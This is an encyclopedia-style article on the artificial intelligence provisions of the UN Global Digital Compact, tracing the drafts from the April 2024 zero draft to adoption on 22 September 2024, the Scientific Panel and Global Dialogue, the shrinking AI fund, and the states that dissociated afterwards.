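# The AI governance provisions of the United Nations Global Digital Compact

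## How the Compact was proposed and negotiated, 2020 to September 2024

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital technology among the member states of the United Nations. They adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, the main document of the UN's Summit of the Future. The Compact's fifth objective concerns artificial intelligence. It commits states to creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other interested parties are to discuss how to govern the technology.

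Most of the Compact is about internet access, the digital economy, human rights online and data. The disputes that twice delayed the text were only partly about AI.

### How the General Assembly agrees a text

The Pact and its annexes form a resolution of the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have one vote each. Assembly resolutions generally do not bind states in law. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' handbook on the Assembly, a resolution can "request" action from the Secretary-General or the Assembly's own subsidiary bodies, but can only "invite", "urge" or "encourage" member states. Resolutions also do not bind the UN's specialised agencies, including the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, which both already work on AI. The Assembly can therefore set up a panel of scientists and ask the UN Secretariat to staff it, but it cannot make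 a government regulate an AI company. If a new body needs money outside the existing budget, the Assembly's budget committee must first review the plan.

The President of the General Assembly usually appoints one or two ambassadors as facilitators for a large text. They write a draft, listen to the delegations, and issue revisions, but they cannot impose wording. The Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote unless a state asks for one, so the facilitators keep revising until they think every state can at least tolerate the text.

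When they believe they have it, they can place the draft under a silence procedure, which means the text counts as agreed if no state objects by a set deadline. Objecting is called breaking silence. In the Compact's case, only the passages that drew objections went back to negotiation, as Veni Markovski of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, told a mailing list in July 2024. The procedure predates the pandemic, although some observers thought it was invented then. The Swiss handbook described it in 2017. In March 2020 the Assembly added a way for its President to pass formal decisions by at least 72 hours of silence while the delegates could not meet, according to the United Nations' *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020).

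### From an anniversary declaration to a zero draft

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page traces the Compact to 2020, when member states marked the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary by making twelve commitments, including "We will improve digital cooperation." A year later, in his report "Our Common Agenda", Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact for states to agree at a future summit. Regulating AI was only one of the possible subjects listed, alongside connecting people who had no internet and giving people a say over their data, according to the overview *Global Digital Compact* by the policy observatory Digital Watch.

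The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden as co-facilitators in October 2022. From January to June 2023 they consulted governments and others, including in eight thematic sessions. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* timeline lists the AI session on the morning of 25 May 2023. That month Guterres published a policy brief for the negotiators. He asked for AI to be transparent, reliable, safe and under human control, and proposed a high-level advisory body on it. He also proposed an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up the whole Compact, but later drafters dropped the idea.

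By then ChatGPT had been out for half a year, and AI had become a higher priority. In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* letter (2023) of 1 September, the co-facilitators admitted that they had not foreseen how technology "would capture the public imagination" that year, and pointed to AI. Zambia replaced Rwanda as co-facilitator on 10 October 2023. From then on, ambassadors Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia wrote and steered the drafts.

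Other international work on AI was under way at the same time. Guterres appointed his High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and governments met at AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States in March on safe and trustworthy systems and one led by China in July on capacity-building, meaning help for countries to gain the skills, data and computing power that AI requires. When the co-facilitators circulated an outline of the Compact in February 2024, they left the AI chapter as a placeholder because other UN talks were still going on, according to Digital Watch's machine-generated summary of the February consultation (2024).

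The placeholder lasted about five weeks, until Milambo and Eneström (2024) sent delegations a zero draft, the first full negotiating text, on 1 April 2024. The draft already included proposals for a scientific panel, a global dialogue and a fund for AI.

### What the parties wanted on AI

Delegations met in New York on 5 April 2024 to hear the zero draft presented. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024) covers that meeting and is the fullest record of governments' views on AI, but software produced the transcript, so individual words may be wrong.

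Milambo said that the Compact was a chance to lay foundations for the international governance of AI, and that action was needed because AI was developing quickly. Milambo also said the new arrangements should be "agile" and complement what countries, regions and industry were doing.

The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that speaks jointly with China, called the proposals a good basis. In a statement read by Uganda, it asked for "a leading role for the UN in AI governance" with equal participation by all countries. In return for its support, the group wanted capacity-building and technology transfer, and it rejected the draft's caveats that any transfer would be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms. China added separately that the UN should be "the main channel for global AI governance" and that developing countries needed a greater say and equal access to the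 technology. In February it had also offered its Global AI Governance Initiative, launched the previous October, as a model for international rules.

The US delegate welcomed the March resolution and said the Compact should build on it, but cautioned that any recommendation for UN governance of AI should rest on "rigorous analysis", fit the mandates of existing UN bodies and "not duplicate existing work". The European Union's ambassador called the AI objective "very detailed and ambitious" and asked what the proposed actions would add at UN level and whether they were feasible. The EU suggested that other forums might be better equipped to set standards or build capacity. It also wanted the text to include a risk-based approach to AI. It did not commit itself on the scientific panel, but said it looked forward to discussing the idea.

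Britain wanted more detail before anyone set up "new permanent structures", and named the panel and an annual dialogue as examples. Canada was "deeply concerned" about the number and size of new institutions and funds. Switzerland asked for a study of the gaps first. Japan raised the UN's cash shortage.

The disagreement was only partly one of poor countries pushing and rich ones resisting. The G77 also said in its statement that new bodies should fill real gaps, given what they would cost, and China too warned against duplication. Singapore, speaking for a group of 55 small states, supported the co-facilitators' approach but asked them to leave the wording open until the High-level Advisory Body had finished its report. Australia and Canada made the same request. The report, "Governing AI for Humanity", came out in September, after the co-facilitators had issued their fourth revision.

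That day, Costa Rica's delegate welcomed the panel, the dialogue and the fund. But she said there was "a vacuum" and asked where the decisions that the panel and the dialogue were supposed to inform would be made.

Russia did not speak on 5 April, and no Russian statement on the Compact's AI provisions has surfaced from the negotiations. Russia's reported objections concern human rights and internet shutdowns.

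Companies and campaigners could comment but not negotiate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, sent comments on the zero draft and testified on three versions of the text. CCIA said it wanted policy that would "support innovation and reduce policy fragmentation". When the final text came out, it praised, among other things, an element on cross-border data flows.

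Civil society groups asked for much more on AI. ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), signed by 35 organisations and two individuals, called for human rights law to apply over the whole life of an AI system, from design to disposal. It cited the UN human rights chief, who had proposed a moratorium on AI tools incompatible with human rights, or an outright ban. The brief asked states and companies to commit to stop using such tools. It also asked the UN to consult outsiders on what was missing before designing any new body.

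### The drafts, and the first broken silence

| Draft | Date on the text | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 1 April 2024 | Presentation on 5 April, first reading on 2 and 3 May |
| Rev.1 | 15 May | Presentation on 16 May, second reading scheduled for 6 and 7 June |
| Rev.2 | 26 June | Consultations from 1 to 3 July |
| Rev.3 | 11 July | Silence deadline 16 July, broken |
| Rev.4 | 27 August | Silence deadline 29 August, broken |

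The schedule slipped early. The first reading was to begin on 12 April, but the G77 asked for more time to consult capitals, and the reading took place on 2 and 3 May, according to a mid-May letter to delegations from Eneström and Milambo (2024). On 3 June they still hoped to circulate the second revision before 20 June and to reach consensus ahead of the High-Level Political Forum, a UN development meeting in July. The second revision (United Nations, *Global Digital Compact*, "rev. 2", 2024) is dated 26 June, and consultations on it ran from 1 to 3 July (IISD, *Talks Advance on Global Digital Compact, Declaration on Future Generations*).

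Nine days later the co-facilitators tried to close the negotiations. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) is dated 11 July and marked "Draft Under Silence Procedure". According to ICANN's *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024), member states received it on 12 July and had until 3 p.m. on 16 July to object. The attempt failed on the day of the deadline. Javier Surasky, a blogger who followed the talks, thought it "diplomatically unwise".

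The UN published no list of the objectors, but there are two informal accounts. In *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), Surasky named the European Union, the G77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and said there were more. Chris Disspain's post in *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance* (2024), sent to a mailing list on the evening of the deadline, gave the same names and added India, Russia and Britain. The shared names are probably right, but the additions rest on one line in an email. Even the shorter list covers most of the UN's membership, so the objections to Rev.3 were not limited to a few states.

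AI was among the reopened subjects. Surasky listed the AI paragraphs, internet governance and the monitoring of states' commitments as the areas in dispute. On AI and other new technologies, he said the United States and China clashed, the European Union leaned further towards restrictions than either, and developing countries wanted to treat AI as a global good. G77 members also disagreed among themselves. Alison Gillwald of the think tank Research ICT Africa told TechCentral that South Africa was among the countries that held out for a solidarity fund for AI development.

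Other objections concerned internet governance and data rather than AI. Markovski's list of reopened passages included the commitment to refrain from internet shutdowns, the definition of who governs the internet, and funding for the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting open to companies, engineers and campaigners as well as governments. Separately, India had complained in April that the draft did not take enough account of data sovereignty, a state's control over the data its people produce.

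### The complaint about closed doors

From July, only member states took part in the negotiations. Three days after the silence procedure was broken, the signatories of the civil society brief protested that Rev.3, unlike the earlier versions, was not public, and asked how anyone could endorse "a text that has been negotiated only among States". Surasky knew the draft's contents through a leak. The DNS Research Federation, which studies the internet's naming system, wrote in *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) that people who had spent years on the process were now "entirely blind" to what governments disagreed about.

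The federation also wrote that outsiders were not consulted between May and late August. That seems slightly overstated, since the UN's timeline lists an online session on 21 June. But the co-facilitators had planned to present Rev.2 at that session, and Rev.2 is dated 26 June.

No direct reply from Eneström and Milambo to the complaint has surfaced. They held another online session for outsiders on 22 August, where speakers had two minutes each and, by the federation's account, there was little debate. Vint Cerf and Carol Roach, who chaired the two leading panels of the Internet Governance Forum (2024), wrote to the two ambassadors on 19 August that the process had been "challenging for all stakeholders" but praised their "good faith and diligence". The criticism is fair, but it applies to much of what the General Assembly does, and the co-facilitators had opened the earlier rounds to more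 outside comment than the rules required.

### Rev.4 and the September talks

Rev.4 reached outsiders on 28 August, again through unofficial copies. Fiona Alexander of American University reviewed it that morning for the same mailing list and reported that it still included the AI panel and the dialogue, along with a proposal for a new UN office on digital technology (Alexander, 2024). The co-facilitators had weakened the language on internet shutdowns. Rev.3 had tied restrictions on internet access to the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality, while Rev.4 required only that they follow national legislation and comply with international law.

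That did not satisfy the objectors, and states broke silence again before the 3 p.m. deadline on 29 August. The internet policy scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter wrote in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) that the objections this time came from Russia and from members of the G77 including India, Eritrea and Iran, and were mainly about references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. He did not mention AI. The DNS Research Federation still counted AI and data governance among the contested subjects in late August, so the AI paragraphs may not have been entirely settled, but they no longer appear to have been what was blocking agreement.

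With just over three weeks left, the co-facilitators turned to talks with individual governments, which Kleinwächter expected in early September. Another text, dated 6 September, was circulating among outsiders a week later. No public account has surfaced of who conceded what. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) counts more than ten states that broke silence before the summit. At least one of them, Russia, was still objecting at the opening session, where it proposed an amendment to the Pact.

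## What the AI provisions say and how they changed between drafts

Objective 5, the AI chapter of the adopted text, has fourteen paragraphs, numbered 50 to 63. Most are statements of principle or requests to others. The main firm promise is to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

### What states promised and what they asked of others

The adopted Global Digital Compact is non-binding, but its verbs vary in strength. States use "commit to" and "will" to make promises about their own conduct, "recognize" and "consider" to agree on a description without promising anything, and "request", "call on" and "encourage" to ask others to act.

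| Verb | What it covers in Objective 5 |
|---|---|
| "commit to" | Fair and inclusive approaches to AI's benefits and risks (52); creating the Panel and the Dialogue (56) |
| "will" | Governing AI in the public interest (53); the four aims (55); AI that respects many languages and cultures (59); capacity-building through existing bodies (61) and between countries (62) |
| "recognize", "consider" | The need for a risk-based approach (50); work already under way elsewhere (51); AI's potential (53); the UN's role (54) |
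| "request" | Appointing new co-facilitators (57); financing options (63) |
| "call on", "encourage", "emphasize" | Technical standards (58); training partnerships (60); more investment (63) |

Many commitments in the other chapters have a 2030 deadline, but none in Objective 5 does. Objective 5 sets deadlines only for the President of the General Assembly and the Secretary-General, who were to act during the Assembly's seventy-ninth session, from September 2024 to September 2025.

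Both sides of the April debate got some of what they wanted in the principles. In paragraph 50, states recognise the need for a "risk-based approach", which generally means stricter rules for more dangerous uses. The European Union had asked for one. The same paragraph calls for "full and equal representation of all countries", which is close to what the G77 wanted. In paragraph 52, states commit to respecting international law, including human rights law, as they pursue AI's benefits and reduce its risks. Paragraph 53 covers local languages and data, and efforts to deal with possible harm to jobs and the environment.

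Paragraph 55 contains four aims. States will:

- assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it;
- make their approaches to governing AI more compatible by sharing best practices;
- help countries, especially developing ones, to build, use and govern AI;
- promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems.

The Panel is meant to advance scientific understanding, and the Dialogue gives governments a place to compare their approaches. Capacity-building has several paragraphs of its own, but Objective 5 provides no body, procedure or deadline for human oversight.

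### The Panel, the Dialogue and the unfinished details

In paragraph 56(a), states commit to establishing the Panel "within the United Nations", with members from many disciplines and a balanced range of regions. They are to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities from the evidence, using existing research and expert networks. States did not settle how many members the Panel would have, who would choose them or how often they would report.

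Under paragraph 56(b), the Dialogue is for governments and "all relevant stakeholders", the UN's usual term for companies, researchers, campaigners and others with an interest. It is to take place alongside existing UN meetings. The paragraph does not specify how often the Dialogue should be held or what participants should produce.

States left those matters to a second negotiation. In paragraph 57, they ask the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to work out the terms of reference and modalities, which cover each body's task, membership, meetings and outputs. Governments were to negotiate these while consulting others. The Assembly adopted the result on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

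### Standards, capacity-building and money

States call on standards organisations to work together on AI standards that "uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights", but do not promise to adopt those standards themselves.

The capacity-building paragraphs are more detailed. They cover education and training, access to open AI models and training data, and computing power that developing countries can afford. States also want small firms to take part in the digital economy and developing countries to have data sets that represent their own populations. States say they will use existing programmes, from the UN and others, for much of this, but they set no funding amount or target.

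In paragraph 63, on financing, states emphasise investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". They request that the Secretary-General develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, taking into account the High-level Advisory Body on AI's recommendations on a Global Fund on AI, and submit the options to the Assembly. States promised to consider a financing plan, but not to create a fund or pay into one.

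### AI provisions outside Objective 5, and the military limit

Paragraph 36(c), in the chapter on human rights and online safety, contains the request that bears most directly on how companies build AI. In it, states "urgently" call on technology companies and developers to keep developing ways to counter harms from AI-enabled content, including hate speech and discrimination, and to tell the public what they are doing. Examples include building safeguards into the training of AI models, labelling AI-generated material, certifying where content came from, and watermarking, which embeds a signal that identifies content as AI-generated. Companies did not sign the Compact, and the clause has no procedure for checking what they do.

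In the chapter on closing digital divides, states also commit to developing and maintaining, by 2030, open-source software, open data, open standards and open AI models "that benefit society as a whole". Few of the Compact's other AI commitments have a date, but this one doesn't require anyone to produce a particular model.

The Compact does not cover military AI. In paragraph 4, states say they will pursue its goal "in the non-military domain". In Rev.2, the co-facilitators put this phrase in four clauses, three on cybersecurity and one on AI. In Rev.3, they moved it from those clauses to the preamble, where it applies to the whole Compact.

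Kiki Fong Lim asked, on the mailing list where Alexander (2024) had shared Rev.4, whether the new position would let states set the commitments aside in military settings. Lim also asked whether intelligence work or the use of soldiers against civil unrest would count as military. The Compact contains no definition that would settle this. A July 2025 draft of the resolution on the two bodies, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), restates the limit and adds that their activities "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes", but it does not resolve the borderline cases either.

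### From the zero draft to the final text

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* (2024) was more specific about AI than the adopted text almost everywhere it proposed an institution. States would have used the compact "to establish the foundations for international governance of AI". From Rev.1 onwards, the aim was to "advance" that governance in ways that complement what countries and others already do.

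| Subject | Zero draft | Rev.1 | Rev.2 | Rev.3 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's reports | Every six months, with early warnings | No schedule | Annual | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Dialogue | Annual, with outside experts and AI safety institutes | Annual contact group of government experts | Annual, among states | Governments and all stakeholders, no set frequency | As in Rev.3, but without the link to the Panel |
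| Money | Fund with a 100 million dollar target | Fund starting with 100 million dollars | Fund with no sum | Financing options | Voluntary financing options |
| UN's role | "central" | "vital" | "critical" | "important" | "important" |
| UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation | Adhere to it | Respect it as a voluntary instrument | Take it into account | Take it into account | Take it into account |
| Safety standards and risk management | Harmonise | Make interoperable | Make interoperable | Replaced by sharing best practices | As in Rev.3 |
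| Human oversight as an aim | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The co-facilitators kept the Panel in every draft but made its task less and less specific. In the zero draft, it was to report every six months, give early warning "as necessary", and help develop common definitions of AI and methods for assessing it. In Rev.1, the co-facilitators removed the early warning and the schedule, and expanded the Panel's subject to include other emerging technologies, as Digital Watch noted in *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024). In Rev.2, they limited it to AI again and restored a schedule, this time annual, but removed the work on definitions and methods. Rev.3 doesn't mention reports.

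The loss of early warning seems more important than the loss of the schedule. Negotiators could add either one later when they wrote the terms of reference, but the task of early warning would have given the panel a reason to speak up between reports if it saw a danger coming.

The provisions on the Dialogue weakened less steadily. The zero draft proposed an annual meeting with experts from companies, universities, civil society and AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models). In Rev.1, the co-facilitators replaced it with an International Contact Group of government experts on AI safety and governance. Outsiders were to support the group's work, but *Update on negotiations for the Global Digital Compact*, by the digital rights alliance AUDRi, criticised the group as largely a matter for member states.

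The name "Global Dialogue" returned in Rev.2, but its participants were still states, and other groups could only provide input. In Rev.3, companies, researchers and campaigners became participants again. By then the Dialogue was no longer annual and the list of its tasks had been removed, so it was less certain when participants would meet or what they would discuss.

The language on the UN involved a similar trade-off. The UN's role went from "central" to "important", which is weaker, but the adjectives alone make the decline look larger than it was. The zero draft described that role as only "supporting" international AI governance, while Rev.3 and the final text describe it as "shaping, enabling and supporting" that governance. The two new bodies also moved from "under the auspices of" the UN to "within" it.

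The final text also weakened the commitment to UNESCO's non-binding 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, without any such compensation. The zero draft would have committed states to "adhere" to the Recommendation, but under the final text they only take it into account as one of several relevant frameworks.

### The disappearing fund

Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would establish a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development. It would start in 2025 with a target of 100 million US dollars in voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations. The money would pay for data sets, computing power, training, and AI applications for development.

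The co-facilitators kept the sum in Rev.1 but called it an "initial amount" instead of a target. In Rev.2 they kept the fund but removed the sum, and the Secretary-General was to consult possible donors and report within twelve months. In Rev.3 they removed the fund as well and invited him to develop "innovative financing options".

The final clause is slightly stronger than the one in Rev.3. States now "request" the options instead of inviting them, and the clause mentions the Global Fund again, although only as a recommendation for the Secretary-General to consider. It also adds the word "voluntary", but contributions to the original fund would have been voluntary too, so the 100 million dollars was never guaranteed. Developing countries lost the promise of an institution with a launch date and a target.

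### How safety standards became best practices

The text softened between drafts. The clause on compatible rules for AI, for example, stayed in the same place, but its content became weaker.

Under paragraph 46 of the zero draft, effective international governance was to support the "harmonization of norms, safety standards and risk management". Harmonising standards means making them more alike, so that, for example, a developer would face similar safety tests in different countries. The draft also gave the Dialogue the job of promoting non-military AI safety standards from the AI safety summits.

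Paragraph 52(b) of Rev.1 of the Global Digital Compact replaced the earlier wording with support for "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". Interoperable standards can differ as long as they work together. For instance, one country might accept another's test results without using the same test. This is less ambitious than the earlier wording, but governments would still need to have safety standards and compare them in some detail.

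Rev.2 of the Compact kept the wording of paragraph 53(b) but began to remove the subject of AI risk elsewhere. In Rev.1, the contact group was to discuss risk management and safety frameworks, and public officials were to receive guidance on managing AI risks. Rev.2 omits both tasks, and its Dialogue is about "shared understandings and emerging best practices".

The aim changed in Rev.3. Paragraph 54(b) of that draft has governments support compatible approaches "through sharing best practices and promoting common understanding", and paragraph 55(b) of the final text keeps this wording. A government can now fulfil the aim by presenting its policies at a meeting, even if it has no safety standards and does not intend to adopt any.

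The chapter still covers safety. States recognise efforts to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" and ask standards organisations to uphold safety, and the Panel assesses risks. But states no longer say that they will support common safety standards themselves. Neither the co-facilitators nor any government has publicly explained this change.

### What the text gained

Digital Watch, in *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024), described the language of Rev.2 as lighter in some places and stronger in others. The additions included the aim of promoting transparency, accountability and human oversight. The zero draft's AI chapter did not mention human oversight of AI, and Rev.1 mentioned it only in a general principle on emerging technologies. From Rev.2 onwards it is a separate aim, which gives governments and campaigners a clear sentence to cite, even without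 a body to put it into practice.

Rev.2 also added the provision for geographic balance on the Panel. Without it, most of the Panel's members could have come from the few countries that have the largest AI companies and best-funded laboratories.

From the first draft through Rev.2, "independent" described the assessments the Panel would carry out. In Rev.3 it described the Panel itself, and in the final text it became part of the Panel's name. This is an improvement, because an independent assessment means less if governments can direct the body that writes it. But the Panel's protection from pressure depends on who selects its members and whether they can take instructions, and states had yet to decide either.

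The co-facilitators also made smaller additions. They added references to AI's possible effects on jobs in Rev.1 and on the environment in Rev.2. Rev.2 also introduced the paragraph on linguistic diversity and the commitment to open AI systems, which the final text changed to open AI models. The zero draft's clause on AI-generated content covered deception and ways of identifying such content. Rev.2 added hate speech, discrimination and safeguards in model training to that clause.

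No version of Objective 5 contained the moratorium that the civil society brief had raised.

### The last changes, in Rev.4

Almost all the wording on AI was in place by Rev.3, even though states reopened the AI paragraphs when they broke silence in July. Kleinwächter, writing for DENIC, found that Rev.4 differed only slightly from Rev.3. Between Rev.3 and adoption, the main changes in Objective 5 were the Panel's name, the financing clause and the removal of the link between the Panel and the Dialogue.

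These changes were probably all in Rev.4. In the mailing-list discussion *Latest on GDC*, which began with Alexander (2024), Jordan Carter reported that a comparison of Rev.4 with the 6 September version showed only two main changes, one on internet shutdowns and one on the wording about child sexual exploitation. Justin Fair of the US State Department confirmed that the co-facilitators had changed only two paragraphs and added that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact. In her note on Rev.4, Alexander still called the Dialogue "annual", but that word is in neither Rev.3 nor the adopted clause, so it was most likely shorthand.

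The link between the Panel and the Dialogue was weakened and then dropped during drafting. In Rev.2, the Panel's reports were to inform the Dialogue, which would have given governments a shared account of the evidence when they discussed AI. In Rev.3, the Panel's work only "could" inform it. In the final text, both bodies appear in paragraph 56 with no stated connection, so the negotiators of the terms of reference had to decide whether the Panel would report to the Dialogue at all.

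## Adoption on 22 September 2024 and the states that stood apart

By the morning of the summit, the public disputes over the AI paragraphs had died down, but their adoption by the Assembly was still uncertain. The Pact, the Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations formed a single draft resolution, so a dispute over any part of it also put the AI provisions at risk. Guterres had three speeches ready, one each for approval, rejection and an unclear result, his spokesman said in WHEC's *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*.

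### The Russian amendment

Philémon Yang of Cameroon, the President of the General Assembly, opened the meeting at 9.25 a.m. and gave the floor to Sergey Vershinin, Russia's deputy foreign minister. His full speech is in the verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024). States had decided two years earlier to agree the summit's text in advance by consensus. Vershinin said they had not done so and therefore had "nothing to adopt today". He complained that delegations had never sat at one table to negotiate the Pact paragraph by paragraph, and that the facilitators had taken their wording mainly from Western countries. He wanted the Assembly to keep negotiating, and had an amendment to propose if it refused.

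The UN General Assembly's *Amendment to draft resolution A/79/L.2* (2024), dated 20 September, would have added one paragraph to the Pact. The paragraph would have reaffirmed that governments drive the UN's decisions and that the UN may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a rule from Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. It would also have asked the Secretary-General to assess whether UN bodies obeyed that rule and whether they duplicated one another's work, "in particular as a result of the adoption of this Pact".

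Six states sponsored it: Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Venezuela's delegate later said his country had helped submit it, but Venezuela is not on the printed list.

The amendment does not mention AI or digital technology, but its review of duplication could have covered the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, since other UN bodies were already working on AI.

### The motion to take no action

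The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, then moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. It used rule 74 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, which lets any delegate propose to adjourn debate on an item. Two others may speak for the motion and two against, and the Assembly then votes on it immediately. If the motion passes, the Assembly drops the proposal without voting on its content.

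Mexico and Cameroon spoke in favour. Mexico's delegate said that nobody had raised the text during the negotiations, and that Mexico also had amendments it would have liked to propose. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, replied that negotiators had heard the substance before and ignored it. Belarus asked the Assembly to consider the amendment on its merits.

The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against. The abstaining states were Algeria, Bolivia, China, Cuba, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Laos, Malaysia, the Maldives, Oman, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka and Thailand. The other 28 member states, including Argentina and Venezuela, are not recorded as voting or abstaining.

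Some news reports got this vote wrong. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts Pact for the Future in move to focus* (2024) gives 143, 7 and 15 as the result of a vote on the Pact itself, and DW credits the motion to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is not the country that proposed it.

The vote figures also do not reliably show which states liked the Compact. India, one of the states reported to have broken silence in August, voted for the motion. China abstained and two weeks later praised the Compact's work on AI.

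### Adoption without a vote

Before the Assembly made its decision, a Secretariat official read out the resolution's expected costs. He gave figures for some of the Pact's requests, but said that no estimate was possible for the Panel and the Dialogue, in paragraphs 56(a) and 56(b) of the Compact, until states had settled their modalities.

Yang then asked whether he could take it that the Assembly wished to adopt the draft. No state requested a vote, and the Assembly adopted it without one as resolution 79/1. A vote would almost certainly not have defeated the text, since 143 states had just voted to protect it, but it would have put the opposition on record and made it harder to speak of consensus.

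States still disagree about whether the Assembly adopted the documents by consensus. Britain, Japan and Australia said afterwards that it had. Nicaragua said that the absence of a vote did not mean all states had agreed, and Syria called the text "non-consensual". Both sides have a point, because at the UN "consensus" often means only that nobody forced a vote.

### Who dissociated, and from what

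A state dissociates when it declares that it is not part of a consensus but does not block adoption. Yang had asked governments to give such explanations either in their national statements at the summit or in a debate on 7 October. The explanations are therefore spread over two weeks, which may be why they are so often confused with the vote on the motion. The table draws on the amendment, the vote and the record of the 7 October debate, the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024).

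| State | Amendment | Motion to take no action | What it dissociated from or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Sponsor | Against | The Pact and the Compact, "especially" certain elements |
| Argentina | Not a sponsor | No vote recorded | The Pact and both annexes |
| Iran | Sponsor | Against | Ten provisions of the Compact, parts of the Pact, and anything contrary to its laws or values |
| Nicaragua | Sponsor | Against | Any implementation of the Pact that violates its sovereignty or laws |
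| Syria | Sponsor | Against | Three provisions of the Pact |
| Venezuela | Said it helped submit it | No vote recorded | Two provisions of the Pact, and others that lacked consensus and conflict with its policy |
| Belarus, North Korea | Sponsors | Against | No dissociation has surfaced |
| Sudan | Not a sponsor | Against | No dissociation has surfaced |
| Türkiye | Not a sponsor | For | The Pact's references to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea |
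| Hungary | Not a sponsor | For | Migration passages in the Pact and the Declaration |
| Israel | Not a sponsor | For | Language on unilateral sanctions |

Only Russia and Argentina dissociated from the Compact as a whole.

On 22 September Vershinin said that Russia would dissociate itself if the amendment failed, and he did so the next day in his national statement, *Statement by Deputy Foreign Minister of the Russian Federation Sergey Vershinin*. Most of his reasons concerned the Pact. He objected that it did not mention non-interference, that it strengthened the UN human rights office, which he called biased, and that it sped up nuclear disarmament.

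His complaints about the Compact itself were that it helped attempts to put "non-governmental entities and governments on an equal footing" in decisions on technology, and that it created review mechanisms with unclear mandates. He welcomed the Declaration on Future Generations, so Russia did not reject the whole package.

Argentina's foreign minister, Diana Mondino, announced the country's dissociation on 22 September. A text filed in the Argentine Chamber of Deputies (2024) quotes her as saying that Argentina wanted to develop without "undue weight" from decisions foreign to its goals. According to La Nación's *Pacto del futuro*, she had given a mismatch with the new government's political and economic priorities as the reason. President Javier Milei repeated the dissent before the Assembly on 24 September.

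The UN's summary of the day, *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, reports only Mondino's remark that every state could interpret the Pact's non-binding aspirations for itself; it does not include the word "dissociate". On 7 October, Argentina's delegate explicitly dissociated the country from the Pact "and its annexes", citing freedom, private property and trade.

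Iran named ten provisions of the Compact that it could not accept, more than any other state, though its delegate did not use the word "dissociate". She said Iran could not accept them because countries had sovereignty over the digital infrastructure, data and services in their territories. All ten provisions come before the AI chapter, which starts at paragraph 50.

The remaining dissociations were narrower. Syria named provisions that gave new tasks to the UN human rights office and the Commission on the Status of Women. Venezuela complained that the Pact left out non-intervention, and called the adoption "forced".

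### Whether anyone was objecting to the AI provisions

The states that dissociated themselves cited sovereignty, human rights, the role of non-governmental groups and the way the facilitators had run the talks. None is on record as having done so because of the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue or anything else in Objective 5.

Some of the objections could apply to AI indirectly. Russia's complaint about equal footing concerned the role of companies and campaigners in taking decisions, so it may not apply to the Dialogue, which is open to them but has no decisions to take under the Compact. The "review mechanisms" are more likely to be the arrangements for following up the whole Compact. Venezuela's call for no new processes without the agreement of all states could cover both AI bodies, but its delegate did not name them.

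Iran did speak about AI directly. Its delegate said any mechanism for governing AI should respect national sovereignty and move forward "with the equal participation of all Member States". This condition for taking part is close to the wording of paragraph 50.

The Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank, also criticised the Compact for "obvious shortcomings" but wanted cooperation within the UN to develop fair rules for AI. Its view is not official policy, but it fits Vershinin's statement, which attacked the Compact but not UN work on AI.

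### What dissociation changes

Dissociating from the Compact has very little legal effect, because the Compact does not bind even the states that accepted it. The United States, which supported the text, told the UN General Assembly on 7 October that neither the Pact nor its annexes altered any state's legal rights or duties. Russia had said almost the same when it introduced its amendment.

The UN told the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado that all member states, including Argentina, had adopted the Pact, and that each could then dissociate itself from part or all of it. Chequeado's *Pact for the future* (2024) concludes that there were no immediate legal consequences, but that Argentina's role in global debates might suffer.

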